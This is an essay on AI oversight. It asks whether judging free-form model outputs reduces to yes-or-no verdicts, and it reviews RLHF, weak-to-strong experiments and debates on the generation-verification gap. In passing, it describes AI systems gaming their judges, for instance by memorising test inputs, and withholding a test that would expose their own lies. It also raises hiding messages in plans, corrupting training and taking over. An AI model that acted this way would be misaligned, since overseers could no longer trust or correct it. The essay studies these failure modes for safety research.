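# Reducing the oversight of open-ended AI outputs to accept-or-reject judgments

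## What it means to oversee a model by accepting or rejecting its outputs

A language model answers a request by producing text, such as an essay, a plan or code. Overseeing the model means finding out whether that text is good, then using it, discarding it or retraining the model. Many researchers study what happens when the overseer is less capable than the model. Many of the experiments use yes-or-no questions, and researchers disagree about how far the results apply to models that write freely.

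Suppose someone asks a model for a program that reads a list of customer orders and returns those from the last thirty days, newest first. A supervisor could teach the model to do this well by writing the program herself as a demonstration and training the model to predict her text, piece by piece. This works only if she can write the program, and the model also learns her mistakes.

She could also pick the better of two programs written by the model, without being able to write either herself. But Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. For example, both programs might crash on an empty list.

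Or she can look at a single program and accept or reject it. That gives the model much less to learn from than a full demonstration, but unlike a comparison, it separates programs that are fit for use from those that aren't. It is also easy to automate. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of code generation, uses a checker that returns 1 if a program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

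The last two methods are attractive because judging an output seems to take less skill than producing one. Lambert says that people and AI models both find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well someone can check outputs and how well they can produce them. If the gap is wide, a person who could never have written a program can still oversee the model that wrote it. People disagree about how wide the gap is for difficult work.

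### Scoring the judge

The generator is the model whose outputs need overseeing. The judge is whatever accepts or rejects those outputs, such as a person, a classifier, a set of tests or a proof checker. Ground truth is whether an output is in fact good, and the judge's verdict is only evidence about that.

Even for code, where checking looks mechanical, tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. A test suite tries a program on a limited number of inputs, so a wrong program can pass, a problem that *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) took 122 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks, and ran each problem's tests on solutions that the collection lists as correct. For 35 of the problems, some of those solutions failed. Some tests accepted only one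 output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that the problem had ruled out.

Suppose a generator writes 100 versions of the orders program, 20 of which are good, and a judge reviews them all. These numbers are invented.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good programs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Bad programs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The true accept rate is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false accept rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good, here 18 out of 26, or about 69%. The judge classifies 90 of the 100 programs correctly, but nearly a third of the programs it accepts are bad because bad programs outnumber good ones four to one. Precision therefore depends on the generator as well as the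 judge. If half the batch were good, the same two accept rates would give a precision of 90%.

Coverage is the probability that at least one of N sampled outputs is good, so it doesn't depend on the judge's skill. Brown and colleagues estimate it from a finished batch by calculating the share of possible N-output draws that contain no good output and subtracting that share from 1. For five programs drawn from the 100 in the table, 20 of which are good, coverage is 1 − (80 choose 5)/(100 choose 5), or about 68%, compared with 20% for a single draw.

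Over a set of problems, coverage is the share that at least one sample solves, and it can rise a lot with more samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, Brown and colleagues found that one model solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If the model had a 15.9% chance of solving any issue on each independent attempt, 250 attempts would have solved nearly all of them, so some issues must be much harder for it than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) discusses earlier work that likewise attributes the way coverage grows with more attempts to very uneven success rates across problems.

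High coverage is worth little, though, unless somebody can tell which of the 250 attempts is the good one.

### How judgments become training

The best-known way to train a model on judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard recipe, which Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022, developers first fine-tune a raw language model on demonstrations until it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Next, people compare its answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. In the reinforcement learning step, the first model, now called the policy, answers a large stock of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model in place of people because human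 ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Comparisons are meant to reduce the inconsistency, since two people who would give the same answer different marks may still agree on which of two answers is better.

The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer B to answer A is σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so no score marks the point at which an answer becomes acceptable, and someone who wants a yes or a no has to choose a threshold. Lambert describes a more direct method, the outcome reward model, which developers train on answers labelled 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and which estimates the probability that a new answer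 is correct. Where a program can check the result, as with much mathematics and code, developers can also use that check as the reward, without a model of human preferences.

### Experiments with a weak supervisor

Overseeing a model this way assumes that the judge can tell good answers from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a model far more capable than any person that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run.

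In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh divides tasks into those that people can do, those that people cannot do but can evaluate, and those that people can neither do nor evaluate. The post describes two approaches to the last group. One is to strengthen the overseer, for instance by having a model argue against another copy of itself in front of a human judge. The other is to accept that the labels will be flawed and try to get the strong model to generalize well from them anyway.

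A weak-to-strong experiment tests that second idea, with a small model in the place of the human. Burns and colleagues fine-tune the small model on ground truth for part of a dataset, then have it label another part, errors included. They train a much larger model on these weak labels. For comparison they train the same large model on ground truth, which gives a ceiling for what it could have done with a perfect supervisor. Weak-to-strong generalization is what happens when the large model, having seen only the weak labels, performs better than the supervisor that produced them. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

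PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling performance − weak performance)

One of their side experiments, on image recognition, illustrates the calculation. The weak supervisor classified 56.6% of the images correctly. A stronger student model reached 64.2% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 74.9% when trained on ground truth. Training on the supervisor's labels gave the student 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over its supervisor, a PGR of about 0.42. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if it had been trained on ground truth. PGR does not measure how good the student is in absolute terms, because even a student trained on ground truth may perform poorly.

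PGR is still in use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which two human researchers spent seven days on methods for training a small open-weights model from a weaker one and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents reached 0.97 on the same chat dataset after five more days. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then vanished in production, which is some reason to be cautious about what a high PGR on one dataset shows.

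Burns and colleagues converted all 22 of their language datasets to yes-or-no classification. A multiple-choice question became several separate items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the large model had to classify that answer as correct or incorrect. They also kept the numbers of right and wrong items roughly equal, as in the favourable half-and-half batch from the example above. Their strong models usually beat their supervisors. The experiments also included chess puzzles, where the model had to produce a move, and reward modelling, where it had to predict which of two chat responses a person preferred. They measured the reward model's accuracy but did not use it to train a policy.

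### Labelling, searching and training

An accurate judge can be put to work in quite different ways, and its accuracy does not mean the same thing in each.

The simplest form of this oversight is labelling, in which someone supplies a batch of outputs and the judge sorts them. For example, a firm might want to know which of its existing programs contain security holes. The verdicts don't affect what is in the batch, so error rates from a similar batch are a fair guide to this one. Researchers also test classifiers this way in weak-to-strong experiments, using a held-out set of items fixed in advance. Burns and colleagues suggest that people might use a superhuman classifier in much the same way, as an "oracle" that they question by hand.

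In search, the judge determines which output the user gets. The generator samples many programs, and the user either keeps the one the judge scores highest, a procedure known as best-of-n, or continues sampling until the judge accepts one. The generator does not change. If each new sample is an independent draw with the same odds, the first program accepted by the judge in the table has a 69% probability of being good, however many samples the user is willing to draw. More sampling raises coverage but not precision, so the user of a search depends on the judge's precision rather than its 90% accuracy as a labeller.

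In training, the verdicts change the generator. Rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, generates and scores answers as best-of-n search does, then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones. The table is then out of date, because it describes the generator before training. Suppose that a few of the 8 bad programs got through by recognizing the test inputs and returning stored answers. Training rewards that trick as much as it rewards a correct program, so the trick may become common, and the 10% false accept rate measured before training may be far too low.

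Optimization pressure is how strongly selection or training pushes outputs towards whatever the judge accepts. Labelling applies none, and search applies more as the number of samples grows. Training can apply much more than search, enough to cause overoptimization, where the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

The same reward model can rank finished answers or supply the reward in training, and a good result in one role does not guarantee a good result in the other. Burns and colleagues hoped that a capability drawn out of a strong model by weak labels would be robust enough to serve as a reward model and withstand optimization, but they left that to future work, along with extending their methods to complicated generative tasks. If a weak supervisor's labels did yield a classifier that separates good programs from bad ones as well as one trained on ground truth,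 what would follow about overseeing a model that writes freely?

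## The argument that yes-or-no judgments are enough

A defender of the classification experiments would answer that a great deal follows, because overseeing free writing also ends in a yes or a no. A supervisor reads an essay, a program or a plan and then either uses it or doesn't. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Whatever form an output takes, overseeing it comes down to accepting or rejecting it.
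2. Weak supervision can produce a judge that makes this decision accurately, even for outputs that the supervisor could not have written or checked.
3. With an accurate judge, a user can get good outputs from a generator by sampling until the judge accepts one.
4. Developers can also train the generator on the judge's verdicts, and the outputs that the judge accepts afterwards will still be good.

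Therefore, an experiment in which weak labels yield an accurate classifier is also evidence about overseeing models that write essays, code and plans.

Critics who say that checking an output can be as hard as producing it reject premise 2. Benchmark questions have known answers, so accuracy on them may not extend to a plan whose flaws take as long to find as a better plan would take to write. Critics who say that searching differs from labelling reject premise 3, because accuracy on a fixed batch doesn't determine how good the first accepted output will be. Critics who expect a trained generator to exploit its judge reject premise 4. A defender can give up premise 4 and still conclude that classifiers help people search, but every version of the argument needs premises 1 and 2. None of these objections applies to premise 1, though it has other problems.

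### Where the argument comes from

The four-step version is a reconstruction. The nearest first-hand statement is in an appendix by Burns and colleagues, who list abilities they would like to draw out of a superhuman model. They want it to tell whether a behaviour puts people's lives or well-being at risk, whether a statement is true, whether a behaviour faithfully follows the user's instruction, and whether code has serious security holes and is safe to run. All four questions have yes-or-no answers, even when they are about a long program or a whole course of action. Burns and colleagues don't claim that every kind of oversight reduces to such questions, so premise 1 is a stronger claim than theirs.

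Their hope of turning such a judge into a reward model corresponds to premise 4. They explicitly assume that either the concepts they extract from the model will withstand heavy optimization or a little optimization will be enough. Their fallback, an "oracle" that people question by hand, avoids this issue. They think even an oracle with some weaknesses might help people work towards a sturdier method, and they would ideally ask it several related questions and check that the answers agree.

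*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly proposes first getting a signal that distinguishes good behaviour from bad, then using it to train the model. The signal should be as good as the verdict of a human overseer who understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on them.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models were already close to being usable judges. He thought GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and would do so when asked. He argued that developers could soon ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the answer as a "human value function". Barnett did not think that this would make an AI system care about the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people he was criticizing, replied in the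 comments that he had always seen the hard part as shaping what a system prefers, not predicting what people will approve of. Barnett's argument therefore supports premise 2, at least for everyday moral questions, but does not bear on premise 4.

### The results that the argument is meant to extend

Burns and colleagues tested three kinds of task, and their results differed a great deal.

| Task | What the strong model produces | PGR from weak labels alone | PGR with the best method |
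|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | A yes or a no | Typically about 0.5 for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | Nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | One move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps between supervisor and student | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | A score for each response | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4, with help from ground truth |

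The best method for the language datasets was a confidence loss. The student normally learns by reducing the mismatch between its own predictions and the weak labels. Burns and colleagues added a second term, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even where the supervisor disagrees:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the weak label + α × mismatch with the student's own yes-or-no answer

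For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 early in training, so the student's own predictions then counted three times as much as the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

The method relies partly on the yes-or-no format. To turn the student's probabilities into answers, Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch came out as a yes, which makes sense because they had balanced the datasets. As they note, this is practical only for classification with few classes, so it couldn't be applied to essays as it stands. Setting the cut-off this way made little difference for most datasets and model pairs, though it helped a lot in a few, so it probably doesn't account for most of the gain.

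Solving a chess puzzle is quite different from writing a plan, because a grader can compare the model's single move with the solution. The trend was also discouraging, since PGR for a given supervisor fell as the student grew. Some large students that learned directly from much weaker supervisors played worse than the same model did with no training on puzzles. Burns and colleagues improved the results by taking smaller steps, with the weak model teaching a slightly larger one, which then taught the next.

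Reward modelling is the closest of the three to judging free text, and it did worst. Burns and colleagues needed two extra steps to reach 0.3 to 0.4. First they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, ignoring which response people preferred, which added 0.1 to 0.2. Then they stopped training when the student did best against ground truth. They call this cheating, since a supervisor who had the ground truth wouldn't need weak labels.

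It isn't clear that free text explains the difference between the language and reward-modelling results. Burns and colleagues list that difference as an open question, and the tasks differ in other ways too. The reward model learned from comparisons, and "ground truth" here meant the response that a human labeller had preferred. A PGR of 1 would therefore have given a very good predictor of labellers' preferences, which is not the same as a judge of whether a response is good. Still, the evidence for premise 2 is weakest in the case where the argument most depends on it.

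Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, complain that earlier work studied binary classification instead of practical alignment tasks. But two of their own three tasks are also yes-or-no decisions: whether a prompt is unsafe (PGR 0.18) and whether an excerpt from a privacy policy is relevant to a question. In the third, a model continues a piece of text and software scores the result for toxicity. They report a PGR of 0.37 for this task, but that is the share of the gap that remained. The average toxicity scores were 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling, so the usual formula gives 0.037/0.059, or about 0.63. The one generative task therefore went better than they report, although a toxicity score captures only one simple property of a text, and the models were small and old.

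More recent methods have strengthened the case for learning from weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a second model that uses the weak teacher's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct, and discards the others. Students trained on the remaining labels matched, and sometimes beat, students trained on ground truth in tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games.

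The yes-or-no format has also persisted. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the technical account of the experiment in which Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97. Its three test sets, which cover chat preferences, mathematics and code, are all binary classification. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried another of the agents' ideas, which had reached 0.78 on the chat data, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge because they had prompted it only for a one-token choice between A and B.

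Burns and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results are evidence for premise 2 but provide almost no evidence about premises 3 and 4. A defender of the argument needs other evidence for those two premises.

### Sampling with a perfect judge

The argument is most appealing when the judge never makes a mistake, accepting every good output and rejecting every bad one. If the user samples outputs until the judge accepts one, that output will be good, whether it is a business plan or a multiple-choice answer. The generator's skill affects only how long the user waits.

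Suppose each output is good with probability p, independently of the others. The user always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p the output is bad and she has to start again. So the expected number of draws until she gets a good output, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. She needs 10 draws on average if p is 0.1, and a million if p is 0.000001.

Whether a million draws is too many depends on what each one costs. A person who takes ten minutes to judge an output would spend an hour and forty minutes on 10 of them and about 19 years, without sleep, on a million. A program that takes one second would get through the million in under twelve days, and many copies could share the work. A generator that is almost always wrong can therefore be perfectly usable if checking is cheap. (These are averages, and users can be unlucky. With p at 0.1, there is a 35% chance that the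 first 10 draws contain nothing good, and it takes 22 draws to have a 90% chance of success.)

Developers can also shorten the search by fine-tuning the generator on accepted outputs. A perfect judge accepts only good outputs, so this training wouldn't teach the generator any of the judge's errors. If fine-tuning raised p from one in a million to one in ten, the expected search would be 100,000 times shorter.

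In *Learning with catastrophes*, Paul Christiano makes a related argument about disasters. He imagines an oracle that can judge from a transcript whether an AI system's behaviour is catastrophic. He thinks it would be straightforward to train a system to avoid catastrophes if the oracle could be asked unlimited questions. Finding someone to play the oracle is hard, since a powerful system might do catastrophic things that look inoffensive to a human. Christiano proposes that the judge be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training.

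The guarantee requires a judge that makes no mistakes, which is a lot to ask. It failed with the orders program, where only 69% of accepted programs were good. A defender can reasonably argue that the perfect case shows what to aim for and that better judges bring users closer to it. The speed of that progress depends on what kind of mistakes remain and how hard the generator searches for them.

### What a correct verdict leaves out

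Premise 1 can fail even with a perfect judge, because a verdict on one output leaves out things a supervisor may need to know.

The simplest thing a yes-or-no judgment leaves out is how good the output is. Two versions of the orders program might both be acceptable, even if one takes a second to run and the other takes an hour. The defender can easily answer this objection by allowing more than one question. Seven questions of the form "is it better than this?" are enough to place a program on a hundred-point scale, since each answer halves the range. A user who wants excellence can also set a higher standard and search for longer. If one program in ten is acceptable and one in a thousand is excellent, the expected number of draws rises from 10 to 1,000. The objection therefore requires only a small change to Premise 1, which becomes the claim that oversight comes down to a series of yes-or-no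 judgments.

A generator that withholds its best work is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer asks a model for ways to test whether AI systems are honest, and the model offers a competent test while holding back one that would expose its own lies. The judge is right to accept the competent test, and nothing about it shows that a better one exists. For a shopping assistant, a defender could fairly say that this makes the model less useful but lets nothing harmful through. That defence is much weaker for safety research, where a mediocre test can leave a danger undiscovered. Raising the bar for acceptance helps if the model sometimes offers the better test, because the judge can then pick it out and training can reward it, but not if the model always holds it back.

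Some faults are visible only across many outputs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI systems that produce research on whether a new model is safe, which someone then combines into an overall assessment. Suppose, for illustration, that the assessment cites four studies, each with a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four missed it is one in 10,000. If all four depend on the same measurement and always err together, the chance is one in ten. A judge could correctly accept each study as competent work, and a developer who assumed the errors were independent would still underestimate the chance that all four missed the danger by a factor of 1,000.

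The defender can reply that the bundle is itself an output, so the judge should accept or reject the whole assessment. The judgment is still yes-or-no, but it now covers much more and may include questions without a clear answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming (secretly working towards its own goals). Existing methods for breaking hard judgments into easier ones assume that a single person can give a clear and correct verdict on each piece. If some pieces have no clear verdict, premise 1 is seriously doubtful, because a perfect judge of them could not exist.

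Some outputs are actions that can't be undone. A user who rejects a bad essay has lost a few minutes, but rejecting an action that deleted a database doesn't bring the data back. In the 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler says that even with a perfect training signal, a system might behave flawlessly throughout training and then fail afterwards, and that a very intelligent one could do irreparable damage in a few actions.

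One answer is to limit the argument to cases where single actions matter little. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano defines such a setting as one where people care about a system's average behaviour over long periods and very little about any small group of decisions. They can then keep collecting verdicts and retraining, and the system's behaviour will change before anything irreversible happens. This requires, among other things, that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources, and those two risks are a large part of what people worry about.

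The other answer is to judge each action before it happens. *Trial without Error* (2017) considers systems that learn by trial and error, which ordinarily have to make a disastrous mistake, or one like it, before they learn to avoid it. A car that is learning to drive can go too slowly for a while, but it must not hit a pedestrian even once. In the paper, a human overseer therefore blocks catastrophic actions from the start of training. The same arrangement would also meet Ziegler's worry if it were extended to a finished system, provided that the judge stays in place after training and sees every action that matters. But a judge who has to approve a plan in advance must work out what it would do, and that may be most of the work of judging a plan she could not have written herself.

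## When judging an output is as hard as producing it

Like Lambert, Leike (2023) held that judging an output is easier than producing it, and he called this a general principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment research at OpenAI. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in; otherwise, nobody would know which athletes were good. A shopper can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. A programmer who is told which line contains a bug and which input triggers it can confirm the bug much faster than she could have found it.

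Leike conceded that cryptography has exceptions to the principle that judging an output is easier than producing it. Signing your name, for instance, is easier than working out whether a scribble is your signature. He cared more about whether the principle holds for the work people want from AI, and he claimed that it holds for academic research, including alignment research. His examples are weak support for that claim. A match has rules that settle who won, and a shopper soon finds out if her phone doesn't work, but people may not discover until much later that an argument for an AI system's safety was mistaken.

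### What NP says about checking

Leike also appealed to computer science, where some problems are clearly much harder to solve than to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes one on which internet security depends. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but anyone who receives the primes can check them in a split second. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (Wei) gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but can be checked by looking over its 27 rows, columns and boxes.

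Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, has a class for such cases, called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a witness, a short piece of extra information that lets a checker quickly confirm the answer. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.) For the question "does this Sudoku have a solution?", the witness is a completed grid. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a witness. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker that can work out the answer alone needs no witness. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If so, there are questions that no computer can answer quickly, even though a checker with a witness can quickly confirm a "yes".

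John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that people read too much into the distinction between P and NP. NP is by definition the class of questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. If P and NP differ, then some of these easy-to-check problems are harder to solve than to check. That result is unsurprising, and it doesn't cover problems whose answers are hard to check.

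### The argument about programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops instead of running forever. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts, so verifying an answer to this task is impossible in general.

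Paul Christiano replied in the comments that most people's intuition comes from everyday experience of reviewing papers, catching fraud and choosing software. He compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, which anyone can meet by building a twelve-inch pile. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precision instruments and a careful definition of "tall", but the judge can avoid the problem by asking for a taller pile. Likewise, if she asks for a program that halts, she might receive one that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and stops only if it finds one. She can send it back without working out whether the axioms are consistent.

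Rejecting every unclear output means that the user needs more draws to find one she can accept. If 20 programs in 100 are good but only 5 are clearly good, she needs 20 draws on average instead of 5. Some tasks may have no clearly good solutions, for instance because every competent plan is too complicated for the user to follow, and she would then reject everything.

Wentworth answered that borderline cases are only part of the problem. A judge's method is vulnerable whenever it has to work for every possible input, because an adversary can look for the input on which it fails. Rejecting unclear programs wouldn't help, because the adversary would send one that looks fine to the judge and to any tool she uses. He also thought that everyday examples are biased, since people mostly outsource work they can check. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers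 to catch everything. He wrote that if missing a problem carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review.

Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write a paper either if they faced the same penalty for including an error. With fraud, he thought delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching it. That is plausible for an employee who fears losing her job, but less plausible when a single bad output could do irreparable harm.

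Christiano's main argument was that flaws are harder to find than to confirm. An attacker can hide a flaw in one place, while a defender has to search everywhere. But AI systems could do the searching, and confirming a flaw is usually easy once somebody points to it. Christiano therefore thought the relevant question was how hard it is to check a correct claim that a piece of software has a security hole. He asked for an example of a hole whose existence is really hard to confirm.

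Wentworth said that he wouldn't expect to notice such examples even if they were common, because recognizing one would itself be hard. As indirect evidence he mentioned juries, whose unreliability suggests that one lawyer can expose a flaw in another's case without the jurors being able to tell. (Another commenter pointed out that juries might also go wrong because courts explain the criteria badly or because jurors ignore them.)

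Christiano thought people could test this by looking for problems that take an hour to recognize, then ten hours, then a hundred. With software, anyone who claims that a hole exists can prove it by breaking into the system. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This is evidence for his claim, although people wrote these programs for a contest, and a more capable author might hide things better.

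Christiano then left the discussion, and another commenter raised a harder problem. A supervisor can easily confirm a particular flaw, but she wants to know that there are no flaws. She could ask an AI system for a flaw, fix it and ask again. When the system stops reporting flaws, she still can't tell whether none are left or it failed to find or mention the next one.

### Witnesses for "yes" and for "no"

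Another commenter suggested semiprimes, which are products of exactly two primes, as a better example than halting. Multiplying the primes 89 and 97, for instance, produces the semiprime 8,633. A judge who sees only 8,633 has to find out how it factors. If she tries each prime in turn, she reaches 89 on the 24th division. She can't rely on the number's appearance, since 8,671 looks much the same but is 13 × 23 × 29. With primes of 1,000 digits, multiplying them is still almost instant, but factoring the result is practically impossible.

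Judging becomes easy if the generator also provides the factors 89 and 97. The judge multiplies them, confirms that both are prime (which is quick even for very large numbers) and accepts. The question "is this number a semiprime?" is therefore in NP, and judging looked hard only because the generator left out these factors, the witness. Factors can also show that the answer is no. For example, 8,671 is not a semiprime because it is the product of three primes, 13 × 23 × 29.

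One of Wentworth's critics similarly objected that the generator in the halting example offered a program without a proof that it halts. A judge could demand a proof and reject any that was too hard to follow. Another critic showed that, for a fixed yes-or-no question, checking never has to be harder than solving, because the judge can ignore the witness and run the solver's method herself. This is correct, but it assumes that she has the method and the computing power to run it, and a weak supervisor of a strong model may have neither.

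The class coNP consists of the questions for which every "no" has a short witness. One commenter observed that "Does this plan hide nothing?" resembles these questions, using the example of a secret message concealed in a plan. If there is a message, someone can point to it and decode it. If there isn't, the judge can't easily verify that just by seeing the plan.

Suppose a plan's effects depend on 30 circumstances, each of which may or may not hold. These can combine in about a billion ways. Finding one combination in which the plan causes a disaster proves it unsafe, but proving it safe may mean checking all billion, unless the plan has some structure that allows a shortcut. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that some claims of this kind have no short proof. The same commenter thought it might be even harder to check whether a series of actions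 is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world. The answer depends on how other people would respond to each action and on what could be done about their responses.

### Fridges, keyboards and contractors

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He looked for one difference in belief that would explain most of his other disagreements with Christiano, and his best guess was that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy. Someone who believes that will expect delegation to work, including delegating alignment research to AI systems. Wentworth expects much of that research to have important faults that the people who asked for it don't notice.

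He drew his evidence from objects in his own house, such as his keyboard and his fridge. If he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. He hadn't noticed them when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no incentive to fix them. A commenter reported that learning more about popular products had instead mostly revealed clever features. The commenter added that anyone can find room for improvement in anything with enough effort, so the disagreement should be about how much effort it takes.

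Wentworth's fridge example mainly counts against the claim that judging an output is easy, not the claim that judging it is easier than producing it. The fridge's owner can tell within a day that it keeps food cold, although she couldn't have built it, but she may never learn that a quieter model cost the same. That much checking is enough to make delegation worthwhile for a fridge, but in safety research, the property that the buyer didn't think to check might be the one that matters most.

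In the comments, Wentworth argued that most real-world problems are outside NP. He couldn't formally specify what would make a fridge the best one for him by his own long-term values. Even a purported proof that a fridge was the best one wouldn't help, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. He gave a similar example of a contractor who writes part of an app. Formal verification tools can in principle prove that code meets a specification, but he thought writing the specification would take at least as much work as writing the code.

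One reply was that choosing a fridge isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense, because nobody has defined a correct answer. That seems right, but it doesn't help the judge. No amount of computing power would tell her what "best for me" means, though enough of it would let her factor any number.

Another commenter explained why writing code can be easier than checking someone else's. A programmer can stick to techniques she understands, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever code is submitted. This matters when moving from classification to free text, because in a yes-or-no benchmark the dataset determines which answer the judge sees. A request for a program or a plan lets the generator choose among many acceptable outputs, including ones that are easy to make and hard to check, as 8,633 was.

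### Measurements of the gap

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured the generation-verification gap in language models for plain facts, where neither hidden flaws nor vague standards complicate judging. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and stated each one in ten differently worded sentences. They trained models from four open families, at two sizes each, on these sentences, then tested whether the models could supply the right answer, confirm it and reject a wrong one.

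The models learned to recognize the facts before they could produce them. At some points in training, they did far better than chance at recognition while producing almost no correct answers, though the gap usually closed with more training. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the earlier ones collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more gradually. When the researchers changed a fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a model like this, used as a judge, could approve an outdated answer.

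They also tested commercial models on real facts. When they asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right about half the time. When they showed it scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Suppose two people disagree about a result, one of them is right, and the model judges each score separately. If its two verdicts are independent, it will accept only the correct score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the incorrect one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

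The comparison makes the judge look better than it is, because a random yes or no is right half the time, while a random basketball score is almost never right. The judge's usefulness also depends on how many of the scores are wrong. If one in ten were wrong, someone who accepted every score would be right 90% of the time, while GPT 5.4 would be right only about 81% of the time. The models were also better at recognizing answers than producing them only for facts they had partly learned, and more reasoning did not close that gap. For facts with very little coverage, they could do neither.

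In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) looked for a gap between judging and producing in creative writing. They had a model write several stories for the same prompt, compare every pair and select the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, which served as ground truth, preferred the selected stories to unselected ones more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

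This is some evidence that the gap extends to free text, but a judge only slightly better than chance at ranking stories would also pass the test. The experiment also measures how far two models agree, so it can't show that either of them can tell a good story from a bad one.

A judge also needs a standard, and developers increasingly ask models to write it as tests, answer keys or marking guides. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models are much better at judging single cases than at writing out everything a standard allows. In one experiment, they gave models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and had them either judge words one at a time or write out all the words that satisfied the rule.

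Chen and colleagues scored both tasks with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × words correctly included / (words included + words that should be included)

If six words satisfy the rule and a model lists four words, three of them correct, its F1 is 0.6. As the models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, so a gap between the two remained.

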